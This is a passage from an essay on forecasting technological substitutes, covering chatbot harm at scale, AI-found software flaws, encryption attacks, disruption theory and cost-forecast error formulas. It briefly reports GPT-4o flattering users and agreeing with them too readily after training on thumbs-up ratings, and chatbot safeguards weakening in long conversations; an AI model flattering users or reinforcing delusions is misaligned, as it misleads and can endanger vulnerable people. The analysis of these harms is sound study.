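A therapist may charge more than $100 an hour and sees one client at a time. If a chatbot costs $1 per million tokens to run and generates 10,000 tokens in an hour, that hour costs about a cent, plus the cost of processing the conversation. A company can so offer it free or for a flat monthly fee, at any hour, to anyone with a phone. Common Sense Media, an American children's charity, found in 2025 that 72% of the teenagers it surveyed had tried an AI companion.

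The number of harmful replies is roughly

people × replies per person × share of replies that are harmful

Developers worked mainly on the last term, the risk of each reply, while near-zero marginal cost greatly increased the other two. Ignoring that increase is the same error as estimating demand for text messages from a period when each one cost 10 cents. Someone who pictured a chatbot as a slightly risky help desk could have estimated the risk of each reply correctly and still badly underestimated the total.

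Long conversations increase the risk of a harmful reply. If one reply in a thousand is harmful and replies are independent, a person who receives 1,000 replies has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful reply. In practice, replies aren't independent, because a chatbot's earlier replies affect its later ones. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could weaken over a long conversation, which single-question tests can't detect.

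The way companies trained chatbots added to the problem. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, partly because the company had given more weight to users' thumbs-up ratings. A person with a growing delusion is likely to rate a chatbot highly for agreeing. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Its staff had discussed the risk of excessive agreement for some time, but the company did not test for it specifically before releasing a model.

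The compute thresholds in AI laws wouldn't have helped much, because a companion app can run on a fairly small model, and the app's danger depends on who uses it and for how long.

### Software flaws

Experts had expected AI to be able to find software flaws, and had measured that ability. Brundage and colleagues warned in 2018 that AI would find flaws automatically and help attackers exploit them. In 2016, the US defence research agency DARPA had already held a contest in which computers attacked and repaired programs without human help.

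DARPA ran a second contest with language models. In its 2024 semifinal, the teams' systems found 37% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. In the 2025 final, they found 86%, or 54 of 63, and correctly repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Each task cost about $152 on average. By then, companies and governments were regularly testing AI models' hacking abilities.

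The people in charge of vulnerable systems still weren't ready. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August 2026 more than 100 companies said organisations had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI, and named hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets. NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames years of underinvestment, or "tech on the cheap", for leaving British organisations exposed to AI that can find longstanding weaknesses. Even a hospital that knows exactly how fast AI is improving may have old equipment that it can't afford to replace and can't do without.

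Unlike a weakness in an encryption algorithm, a software flaw can usually be fixed by installing a patch once the developer has written one. AI can search for flaws at very low marginal cost, but there are too few people to check the reports, write the patches and install them.

### Not named, not measured or not acted on

These cases involve three failures. People may fail to name a risk, name it but never estimate its size or date, or measure it and then do too little.

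| Risk | Where it failed | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Delusions among chatbot users | Not named in the two risk lists | A few specialists had written about it |
| Suicide and chatbots | Named, not measured | Example in 2021; first large figures in 2025 |
| Mathematical attack on current encryption | Named, not measured | No regular forecast of when it might happen |
| Weak new algorithms, such as SIKE | None of the three | Public testing exposed it before NIST made it a standard |
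| Quantum computers | Measured, acted on slowly | Yearly surveys since 2019; deadlines up to 2035 |
| AI-found software flaws | Measured, not acted on enough | Contests and tests since 2016; old systems still in use |

Whether delusions, in the first row, count as a missed risk depends on which list one reads. Both lists discussed here omit them, but Weizenbaum had described them before most of today's AI researchers were born. A forecaster who searched widely enough could probably have found every risk in the table before it caused harm, along with hundreds of others that never did. Estimating a risk's probability, even roughly, is therefore much more useful than naming it.

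People could have measured chatbot harms earlier at little cost. From the time ChatGPT launched in 2022, OpenAI could have counted conversations about suicide, or hired clinicians to pose as users for several weeks. A useful measure of the encryption risk is harder to identify. Mathematicians surveyed in 2020 would probably have given it a low probability, because elliptic curves had resisted attacks so well and AI could not yet do research mathematics. Tests of whether AI could rediscover known attacks would have been more informative, but only once models were good enough to find some of them.

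Adam Raine's family alleges in its complaint that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90% confidence, and that the conversations continued. If that is correct, OpenAI was measuring the danger to him as it happened, but its response failed.

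## What the cases share and how to forecast with substitutes in mind

Cryptographers had known for decades that somebody might find a mathematical attack on current encryption, but nobody regularly forecast when. Most of the other forecasters also had some idea of the technology that would prove their forecasts wrong. The table compares all eight cases, using encryption as the example for AI risks. The first visible sign is the earliest public result that a well-read forecaster could have noticed. Such results are much easier to identify in hindsight.

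| Incumbent → substitute | Did forecasters name the substitute? | First visible sign, and time to takeover | Who built it | Cost that mostly vanished | What the incumbent kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites → optical fibre | Yes, but overestimated its cost | Low-loss glass fibre, 1970; about 20 years | Glass makers and telephone companies | Extra capacity on an existing route | Television and remote places |
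| Paper mail → internet messages | Yes, but expected it too early | Email between computers, 1971; about 30 years | Researchers, then internet companies | Carrying each message | Parcels and much advertising |
| Coal and gas → solar panels | Yes, but overestimated its cost | Solar cells on a satellite, 1958; no takeover yet | Panel makers, now mostly Chinese | Fuel | Most electricity, especially at night |
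| Laboratory structures → AlphaFold | Knew of such methods but left them out of the count | Papers on linked mutations, 2011; about 10 years | University groups, then DeepMind | Laboratory work on each new shape | Drug binding and checking predictions |
| Weather simulation → learned models | Not in 2016; thought it unlikely in 2020 | ECMWF's experiment, 2018; about 7 years | An independent researcher and technology companies | Most computing for each forecast | Starting conditions and fine detail |
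| Older AI models → cheaper new ones | Yes, but without a trend | A model beating one four times its size, 2022; 1 to 3 years | The same AI companies and their rivals | Most computing for a fixed task | Users with software built around them |
| Large training runs → copying and open weights | Specialists did; the legal thresholds ignore it | Paper on distillation, 2015; about 10 years | Mainly Chinese companies | Training from scratch | The lead |
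| Quantum attack → mathematical attack | Yes, but never dated it | Attacks found with Claude, July 2026; 5 months | AI companies testing their models | Unknown, perhaps experts' time | The threat to RSA |

### What held each substitute back

In seven of the eight cases, the forecasters or their close colleagues already knew of the substitute. The exception is ECMWF's 2016 strategy, which came out two years before ECMWF researchers published their first paper on learned weather models.

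Cost was only one of the things forecasters misjudged about substitutes. Fibre, solar panels and chatbots all worked at the time of the forecast but looked too expensive. ECMWF's 2018 learned weather model already needed very little computing power to run, but its forecasts were poor, and meteorologists misjudged how fast such models would improve. Biologists made the same mistake about computer models of proteins. Electronic mail was cheap and worked well, but few households could receive it.

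A forecaster therefore has to ask what is holding the substitute back. Low accuracy, not cost, was holding back neural-network weather forecasts in 2019, so the figure to watch was their accuracy compared with that of ECMWF's own model. For electronic mail, it was the share of households online.

AlphaFold, learned weather models and distilled language models all learned from the incumbent's output, so the incumbent's growth was an ambiguous sign of its prospects. Every structure a laboratory deposited was a success for the laboratory, but it also gave AlphaFold another training example. Fisher and Pry's model can't represent this because it treats an old and a new technology only as competitors. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) criticizes the model for this, since technologies interact in many other ways.

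The pattern is partly true by definition, because a learned model needs correct answers to learn from and the incumbent usually has most of them. Forecasters can still use it by looking for a large public archive of answers in a standard format. An archive isn't enough by itself, though. AlphaFold 3 learned from the same archive as AlphaFold 2, but it often puts drug molecules where they can't fit.

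Software substitutes have also arrived with less warning. Fibre, internet mail and solar power needed 20 years or more to take hold after the first sign, because somebody had to lay cables, connect homes or build factories. A learned weather model runs on existing chips, and anyone can download it. ECMWF had one in operation only three years after Keisler's model, while its strategies each cover ten years.

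### Outdated assumptions

The political scientist William Ascher offered one explanation for such errors in *Forecasting* (1978), which examined fifty years of expert forecasts of population, the economy, energy, transport and technology. He found that a forecast's core assumptions usually mattered more than its method, and he coined the term *assumption drag* for the habit of keeping an assumption after new data have contradicted it.

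Solar power is the clearest example, because modellers kept assuming minimum costs that real prices had already fallen below, and year after year the IEA projected flat growth. In a large model, an assumption like this may sit in a file that the current staff didn't write and rarely open. An easy remedy is to record the date and source of every important assumption and check the oldest ones first.

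Assumption drag can't explain the postal forecast of 1982, because OTA gave up the old assumption of steady growth in mail far too soon. It also doesn't cover assumptions that fit all the data so far, such as the steady growth in protein coverage that Nair and colleagues had checked against past data. Ascher (2005), in *Forecasting for Environmental Decision Making*, warns that such a check can expose a bad method but can't show that a good one will keep working. Agreement between models can't show this either, because they may all have left out the same thing. Ascher notes that many long-term environmental models left out technological progress.

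### Christensen's theory of disruption

A better-known explanation is *disruptive innovation*, a theory that Harvard business professor Clayton Christensen set out in a 1997 book. In this theory, a successful company keeps improving its product for its best customers until the product is better than most people need. A rival then sells something worse but cheaper or more convenient, at first to customers the company doesn't much want. The rival's product improves until it is good enough for everyone. The company could respond but doesn't, and it loses its market.

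Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested the theory in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015). They questioned about 80 experts on 77 cases that Christensen and a co-author, Michael Raynor, had presented as disruptions. They didn't mention disruption until the end of each interview, to avoid leading the experts.

| Element of the theory | Cases that showed it |
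|---|---|
| Established companies were steadily improving their products | 53 of 77 |
| The products outgrew what customers needed | 17 of 77 |
| The companies could have responded but failed to | 47 of 77 |
| The companies floundered | 48 of 77 |
| All of the above | 7 of 77 |

If the four elements were independent, about four or five of the 77 cases would show all of them by chance, so the seven that did are weak support for the theory. King and Baatartogtokh point out in *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation* that the sample should also have favoured the theory, because Christensen and Raynor had picked the cases themselves. Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) replies that the test reads the theory very literally. A looser reading would fit more cases, but it would make the theory less useful for predicting which products will be disrupted.

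The theory doesn't fit weather forecasting very well either. Nobody thought ECMWF's forecasts were better than they needed to be, and ECMWF had its own learned model running within a year of testing the outside ones. But learned weather models started out much worse than the incumbent, and experts dismissed them for it. The theory is a useful reminder that experts can dismiss a substitute because its early versions are poor.

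King and Baatartogtokh found another cause that fits more of the cases here. In at least 40% of their 77 cases, changing conditions had increased the advantage of operating on a large scale. Online booksellers' costs, for example, kept falling as they sold more, while a chain of large bookshops needed nearly all its customers to cover its fixed costs. A substitute with a marginal cost near zero is an extreme example of this advantage.

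### Substitutes that never took over

All of these cases attracted attention because a forecast went wrong in an interesting way. People write much less about predicted substitutes that failed, which makes warning signs look more reliable than they are.

Suppose that one in ten proposed substitutes takes over its market, and that a certain sign appears in 80% of the ones that succeed and 30% of the ones that fail. Out of 1,000 proposals, 80 successes and 270 failures would have the sign, so a substitute with the sign would have only a 23% chance of succeeding. Someone who studies only the successes will find the sign in 80% of them and think it very reliable.

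The National Research Council suggests questions for spotting a disruptive technology, such as whether it offers a new capability, combines with other technologies, or requires users to change their behaviour. AT&T's video telephone, the Picturephone, would have done well on all of these.

AT&T showed the Picturephone at the 1964 New York World's Fair and began selling the service in Pittsburgh in 1970, for $160 a month. It expected about a million sets to be in use by 1980, but the number peaked at around 500. AT&T abandoned the service during the 1970s.

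Using a Picturephone was expensive for the customer, and one long-distance picture took up about as much network capacity as 100 voice calls. The service also had the p² problem of electronic mail. Even if AT&T's forecast of a million sets had come true, they would have been about 1% of American telephones, so only about one in 10,000 random pairs of telephones could have exchanged pictures.

People did eventually make video calls in huge numbers, once they had cameras in their laptops and phones and paid a flat rate for internet access, which made one more call almost free. AT&T was right that people would want video calls, but it was about 40 years early and had the wrong device. Some false alarms therefore correctly predict what people will want to do but not the device they will use.

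Nuclear power failed to become cheap for a different reason. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". Historians disagree about whether he meant ordinary reactors or nuclear fusion, which the commission was then researching in secret, but the commission's later forecasts were certainly about ordinary reactors. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) describes one from 1962 that extended past growth in electricity demand, assumed a rising nuclear share and was optimistic about costs. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, growth in demand fell to a few per cent a year. The predicted fall in the cost of nuclear plants didn't happen, and by the 1980s new American orders had stopped. In 2000, nuclear power supplied about 20% of the country's electricity.

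A reactor has a low marginal cost because it uses little fuel, but it is expensive to build. Suppose a 1 GW plant costs $6 billion to build and its owner has to pay investors and lenders $450 million a year. If it runs 90% of the time, it produces 7.9 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so the construction cost is 5.7 cents per kilowatt-hour. Fuel might add 0.6 cents. Free fuel would reduce the total by only about a tenth, and the owner can't spread the fixed cost over many more kilowatt-hours because the reactor already runs almost all the time.

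Solar panels have the same limit on output, but their fixed cost fell. Factories make millions of nearly identical panels, while companies built reactors one at a time, on site, often under changing safety rules. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports that nuclear electricity became two or three times more expensive, while the price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. It also cites a finding that, for several decades, expert forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three. Forecasters had no cost record to consult in 1954, when nobody had built a commercial nuclear plant, but by the late 1970s the record showed costs rising.

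Christensen also raised false alarms. In 2003, he and Raynor predicted that ultrasound would disrupt X-ray and other radiation imaging. The older methods improved so much that ultrasound ended up in specialised uses such as prenatal care. Christensen and Joseph Bower had earlier warned makers of 2.5-inch disk drives that smaller 1.8-inch drives would overtake them. When a marketing executive at one manufacturer publicly disagreed, they replied that he was making "exactly the mistake we warn against". The executive was right, and manufacturers no longer make 1.8-inch drives.

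### Forecast the function before the device

Video calling shows why it helps to separate the job from the machine. Koh and Magee (2008), in *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, do this with long historical records. They define a job such as storing energy or moving information, then measure performance as output divided by something scarce. For energy storage, this might be watt-hours per kilogram. For computing, it might be calculations per second per dollar. At each date they take the best technology available, whatever it is, and fit an exponential curve:

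performance = a × e^(gt)

Most of the records cover more than a century. Information technologies improved by 19 to 37% a year and energy technologies by 3 to 13%. Performance rarely jumped, even when one technology replaced another. For example, when lithium batteries replaced lead-acid ones as the lightest way to store a given amount of energy, energy stored per kilogram kept improving at about the same rate.

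This would have been a useful check on ARINC's comparison of satellites and fibre. Koh and Magee find that the bandwidth of communication cables, relative to their cost, improved by about 19% a year between 1850 and 2004, or nearly sixfold in ten years. ARINC expected the price of satellite capacity to fall by about a third during the 1990s and the price of fibre to stay almost the same. If the long-run trend continued, the comparison was missing something. An engineer in 1981 would have found a somewhat different rate, because Koh and Magee's data include the later fibre boom, but the gap between the trend and ARINC's forecast was large.

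The trend in how well a job is done doesn't show which technology will continue it. Koh and Magee say their method is also poorly suited to short-term forecasts. It works less well for energy than for information, because technologies that do the same job improve at very different rates. Energy stored per kilogram rose by 2.8% a year for batteries and 14.8% for capacitors, though capacitors still stored only about a hundredth as much. The method can also miss a change that is about to happen. In 2008 Koh and Magee saw no trend suggesting that lithium-ion batteries would beat lead-acid ones on energy stored per dollar. Lithium-ion prices have since fallen by roughly 90%.

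Epoch AI already has a measure of this kind for AI, the cost of reaching a given test score. It counts any company's model that reaches the score, by whatever method.

### Keep a record of every rival

Besides the trend for the job, a forecaster needs a list of the technologies that might do it, including those with almost no market share. The list should record each technology's cost and performance on the job, and the date they were measured. ARINC's record for fibre, for example, effectively stopped in 1990.

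Prices and dates are enough for a first forecast. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares experience curves, which need figures for cumulative output, with simple trends over time. The experience curves forecast costs only slightly better. The two methods also tend to be wrong in the same direction, so agreement between them is weak evidence that either is right.

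Once a substitute has a measurable share f of the market, the most informative graph plots its log-odds, ln(f / (1 − f)). Fisher and Pry's model implies that this graph shows early growth that is hard to see on a graph of f itself.

Solar power, for example, supplied about 1% of the world's electricity in 2015 and about 8.5% in 2025. Its log-odds rose from −4.6 to −2.4, or 0.22 a year. If they kept rising at that rate, solar would supply half of all electricity in about 2036 and have a takeover time of 20 years. That calculation ignores nights, winters and the capacity of the grid, so it is more useful as a reason to study those limits than as a forecast. Wagenvoort also found that real adoption curves are asymmetric, whereas a straight log-odds line implies that growth in a technology's share slows down in the same way it sped up.

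Some takeovers are much faster. The National Research Council reports that the ratio of VHS tapes to DVDs used for watching films at home went from 9:1 to 1:9 in less than five years. At that speed, a substitute's share grows from 1% to 10% in under three years, so a forecaster who updates the graph every five years could miss the whole early stage.

Cost records are more reliable than forecasts of use. In 2015 Farmer and Lafond extrapolated the past growth of solar output and found that solar could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. Solar now supplies less than a tenth of electricity, and electricity is only part of energy use, so reaching 20% by 2027 would take extraordinary growth.

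### How forecast error grows with time

Farmer and Lafond did the backtests that Way and colleagues later relied on for their energy forecasts. Their main result is a formula for how wrong a cost forecast is likely to be. They assume that the logarithm of a technology's cost changes by an average of μ a year, plus a random shock with standard deviation K. If a forecaster estimates μ from m years of data, the variance of the forecast error τ years ahead is

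K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the brackets comes from the shocks, which add up over time. The τ²/m comes from misjudging the trend, an error that grows with every year the forecaster extends the trend. Doubling the horizon therefore more than doubles the variance. Shocks in one year also tend to carry over into the next, and Farmer and Lafond add a correction for this. The correction raises the variance of their solar forecast at ten years by about 80%.

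Their figures for solar modules are μ = −0.10, K = 0.15 and m = 33. The table applies the corrected formula to a technology that has the same figures and costs 100 today.

| Years ahead | Median forecast | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 67–122 |
| 5 | 61 | 24–153 |
| 10 | 37 | 9–153 |
| 20 | 14 | 1–130 |

Even with 33 years of data and a steady trend, the top of the ten-year forecast range is 17 times the bottom. The solar forecast can now be checked against 2024 prices. Starting from 82 cents a watt in 2013, the formula gives a median of 27 cents for 2024 and a range from 6 cents to $1.24. Chinese factories were selling modules for roughly 10 cents that year, inside the range but near the bottom.

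The formula also gives the chance that one technology will undercut another. Suppose solar modules start at three times the cost of a rival whose cost never changes. If solar's cost falls at 10% a year, its median forecast reaches the rival's cost after about 11 years. The chance that solar is cheaper is about 10% after five years and 78% after twenty. ARINC gave a single crossover distance for each year, which would have been much more useful with probabilities like these.

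Technologies that improve faster are less predictable. Across Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies, K rises by about 0.076 each time μ falls by 0.1. DNA sequencing had the fastest fall in cost, at 57% a year, and by far the largest shocks. The cost of running AI at a fixed quality has been falling faster than any cost in their data, so its forecast range should probably be very wide, but nobody has tested whether the relationship holds at such speeds.

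### Adding a chance of bypass

These ranges are based on the past costs of a single technology. They account for sudden changes in its cost trend, which appear in Farmer and Lafond's data, but not for the possibility that a different technology replaces it while its cost follows the expected path.

A forecaster can add that possibility by hand. If the chance of a bypass is h each year, the chance of at least one in τ years is

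1 − (1 − h)^τ

With h at 5%, the chance over ten years is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

Suppose the forecaster wants the cost of the job, whichever technology does it. The incumbent has the same figures as in the solar example, and a substitute that arrives within ten years will do the job in year ten for a tenth of the incumbent's cost. If h is 5%, there is a 60% chance that no substitute arrives and the ordinary forecast applies, and a 40% chance that one arrives and every cost in that forecast is divided by ten. The table shows the combined forecast for several values of h.

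| Yearly chance of bypass | Chance over ten years | Median cost in year ten | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 37 | 9–153 |
| 1% | 10% | 33 | 2–148 |
| 5% | 40% | 19 | 1–130 |
| 10% | 65% | 6 | 1–107 |

A 5% yearly chance of bypass (h) halves the median and cuts the bottom of the range to about a seventh, while the top hardly moves. The bottom is also less sensitive to which nonzero h is chosen. Raising h from zero to 1% cuts it by about three-quarters, and raising h from 1% to 10% only about halves it again. The median, by contrast, changes little at 1% and then falls steeply as the ten-year chance of bypass passes one half.

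The size of the saving affects the median less than the bottom of the range. If the substitute were 100 times cheaper instead of ten, the median at 5% would fall only from 19 to 18, but the bottom of the range would fall to about 0.1.

The 5% is little more than a guess. The first table can't provide a better number, since it includes only cases where something unexpected happened. A proper estimate would require following a random sample of technologies over time. If a researcher tracked ten of them for ten years and saw five bypasses, the best estimate would be 5% a year, but the data would be consistent with anything from about 1.6 to 12% a year, or a ten-year chance of 15 to 71%. Five bypasses would be a lot for such a small sample, so a real study might produce even weaker evidence.

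The chance should also vary by technology and year. It should be higher when the record of rivals includes one that is improving quickly, and lower when the only candidate is getting more expensive, as nuclear power was by the late 1970s. In 2016 a forecaster might reasonably have given learned weather models 1% a year. By early 2023, when Pangu-Weather was rivalling ECMWF's own model in real time, 5% would have been much too low.

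A planner can still use the calculation without settling on one annual chance of a bypass. ARINC was advising on cables that would last 33 years. If the annual chance is 5%, the chance of a bypass within those 33 years is 82%, and even at 1% a year it is 28%. For equipment that pays for itself in five years, the chances of a bypass before then are 23% and 5%.
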